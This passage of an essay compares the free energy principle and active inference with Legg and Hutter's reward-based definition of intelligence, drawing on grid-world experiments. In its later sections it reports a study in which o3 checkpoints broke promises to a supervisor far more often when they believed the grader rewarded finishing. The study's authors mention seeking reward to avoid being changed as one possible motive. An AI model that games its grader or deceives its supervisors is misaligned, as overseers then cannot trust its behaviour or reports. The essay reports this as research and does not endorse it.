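*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) argues that the free energy principle is more like Noether's theorem than the principle of least action. The principle of least action includes the empirical claim that physical systems move as its equations describe, which experiments could have disproved. Noether's theorem connects symmetries with conservation laws. It implies, for example, that a system's energy is conserved if the laws governing the system do not change over time,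 but it doesn't establish which systems meet that condition. Similarly, the free energy principle offers an interpretation of any system that meets its conditions, but it makes no predictions until somebody chooses a model.

The reply about specific models is correct, but it limits what a successful test can show. If a model predicted how the connections between cultured neurons would change, and they changed in some other way, researchers would discard the model and keep the principle. A successful prediction should therefore count mostly as evidence for the model.

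Defenders have also widened the principle's scope in answering other objections. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers the complaint that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket by arguing that essentially all systems with enough dimensions have one, if the boundary is allowed to leak a little. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) answers the objection that living things exchange matter with their surroundings by allowing the boundary to move and change. These may be good defenses of a theory of physics, but they are a disadvantage for a definition of intelligence, because a property that nearly everything has cannot distinguish intelligent things from other things.

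Some of this criticism now comes from inside the field. Maxwell Ramstead, a co-author of the 2022 paper, gave a talk in September 2026 on what the principle is. His abstract, in the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) announcement, says it has been proposed as an empirical principle, a theory of every "thing", a metaphysics of mind and a theory of consciousness. He adds that these can hardly all be true at once, and that in some respects the principle has yet to live up to the hype.

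Reward maximization is no better as a definition if we can choose the reward after seeing the behavior. We can assign a reward of 1 to each action an agent took and 0 to any other, and the agent will have maximized that reward whatever it did. The definition would then include even a stone, which maximizes a reward for lying still.

The remedy for both theories is to state the goal before observing the behavior. Suppose someone claims that a dog and a rolling stone both want to get to the bottom of a hill. If we put a fence in the way, the dog will go around it and the stone will stop. If we then move the dog's dinner to the top, the dog will turn around. Legg and Hutter's definition already states the goal first, because it fixes the environments and their rewards before the agent acts. To do the same for self-evidencing, we would have to write down the agent's preferences in advance and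 then test how well it satisfied them in different environments.

### Having an objective and being good at it

Two agents can pursue the same objective and differ greatly in how well they do. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* shows this with four types of agent on a 3×3 grid. All of them minimized expected free energy and had to get from one corner to the opposite one in four moves, without knowing at first where each move led. Only 6 of the 256 possible plans succeed. Some agents had a strong preference for a particular square at every step, which amounted to directions for the whole route. From the eighth episode on, all ten agents of this type reached the goal every time. Other agents strongly preferred only the final square. Many of them began to fail around the fiftieth episode and soon recovered, but they never became fully reliable.

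The paper traces these failures to plans the agents had rarely tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gives a preference of 92% to the goal and 1% to each of the other eight squares. A plan it knows will work passes through three other squares before reaching the goal, so its risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9. For an untried plan, the agent may consider all nine squares equally likely at every step. The risk is then 1.91 a step, or 7.6 over the four steps, because a vague prediction is closer to the preferences than a confident prediction of the wrong square. So the agent gives the untried plan a better score than the one that works.

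A reward maximizer whose rewards were the same log preferences would expect −13.9 from the known plan and −16.4 from the untried one, so it would take the known plan. The active inference agent's choice has some value as exploration, and the actual programs had other features that usually kept them heading toward the goal. But an agent can minimize expected free energy, as it calculates it, and still fail to reach its goal.

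Reward maximizers can fail in the same way when their beliefs are wrong. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. Saying "yes" wins the note and saying "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player will say "yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Saying "yes" was still the intelligent choice given what the player knew. Legg and Hutter therefore define intelligence by average success across many environments rather than success on a single occasion.

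### The reward that trains a system and the goal it pursues

The phrase "reward maximizer" can describe a system trained with rewards or one that aims at getting reward, but a system trained with rewards may not aim at getting them. Researchers once trained a program to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

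Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this difference in language models. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model that does what its developers want will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues further trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

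They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that did not include safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so in this test further training made the model much more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. The trend varied across Højmark and colleagues' other tests. Their method can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself, because they count both as reward-seeking.

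Knowing the reward used to train a system is not enough to know its goal, which weakens any definition that treats the two as the same. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's goal. It gives the same score to an agent whose goal is reward and an agent that has a different goal but earns just as much. This is reasonable for a measure of ability, but it leaves out part of what "goal-directed" means.

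When a designer writes the preferences by hand, active inference has the advantage that anyone can read the program and see which outcomes it pursues. This advantage mostly disappears if the program treats reward as an observation and prefers high values of it, as larger applications commonly do. Such a program seeks reward by design, so if it came to believe that a grader rewarded broken promises, it would have a reason to break promises.

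### Who supplies the preferences?

Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, argues that active inference is a crucial foundation for AI agents that learn from experience without people continually engineering their rewards. Such agents would be valuable because good rewards are hard to specify and bad ones can teach a system the wrong thing.

Curiosity alone won't make a household robot wash the dishes, so a designer still has to give it a preference for clean dishes. The most reliable agents on the 3×3 grid were those whose designers had specified every step of the route. In reinforcement learning, this would count as a great deal of reward engineering.

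The agent could instead learn its preferences from experience, as one agent in Sajid and colleagues' tests did. They reason that outcomes an agent can achieve help to keep it viable. The designer then doesn't have to specify the preferences but also can't control them, so a robot that spent its first week stuck in a corner might learn to prefer corners.

Wen's proposal is more plausible for goals that stay the same throughout an agent's life. A designer could specify once that a robot should keep its battery charged and avoid damage, and leave the rest to learning. The designer could do the same with a fixed reward, so they save effort by choosing goals that don't need constant revision. Active inference may help the agent explore while pursuing those goals, but the designer still has to supply them.

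Legg and Hutter give the better definition of goal-directed intelligence because theirs can rank systems and fixes the goals before the test begins. Self-evidencing is more useful as a proposal about how an agent might work, and it explains more naturally whose goals the agent pursues. But the strengths of Legg and Hutter's definition do not depend on reward. One could replace V with any score between 0 and 1 for how well an agent meets a stated goal. For the agent that should match a 70/30 preference between two rooms, the score could be exp(−KL divergence). An agent that mixed the rooms correctly would get 1, and one that always entered the first room would get 0.70. Active inference agents and reward maximizers could then take the same test, on goals of both kinds.
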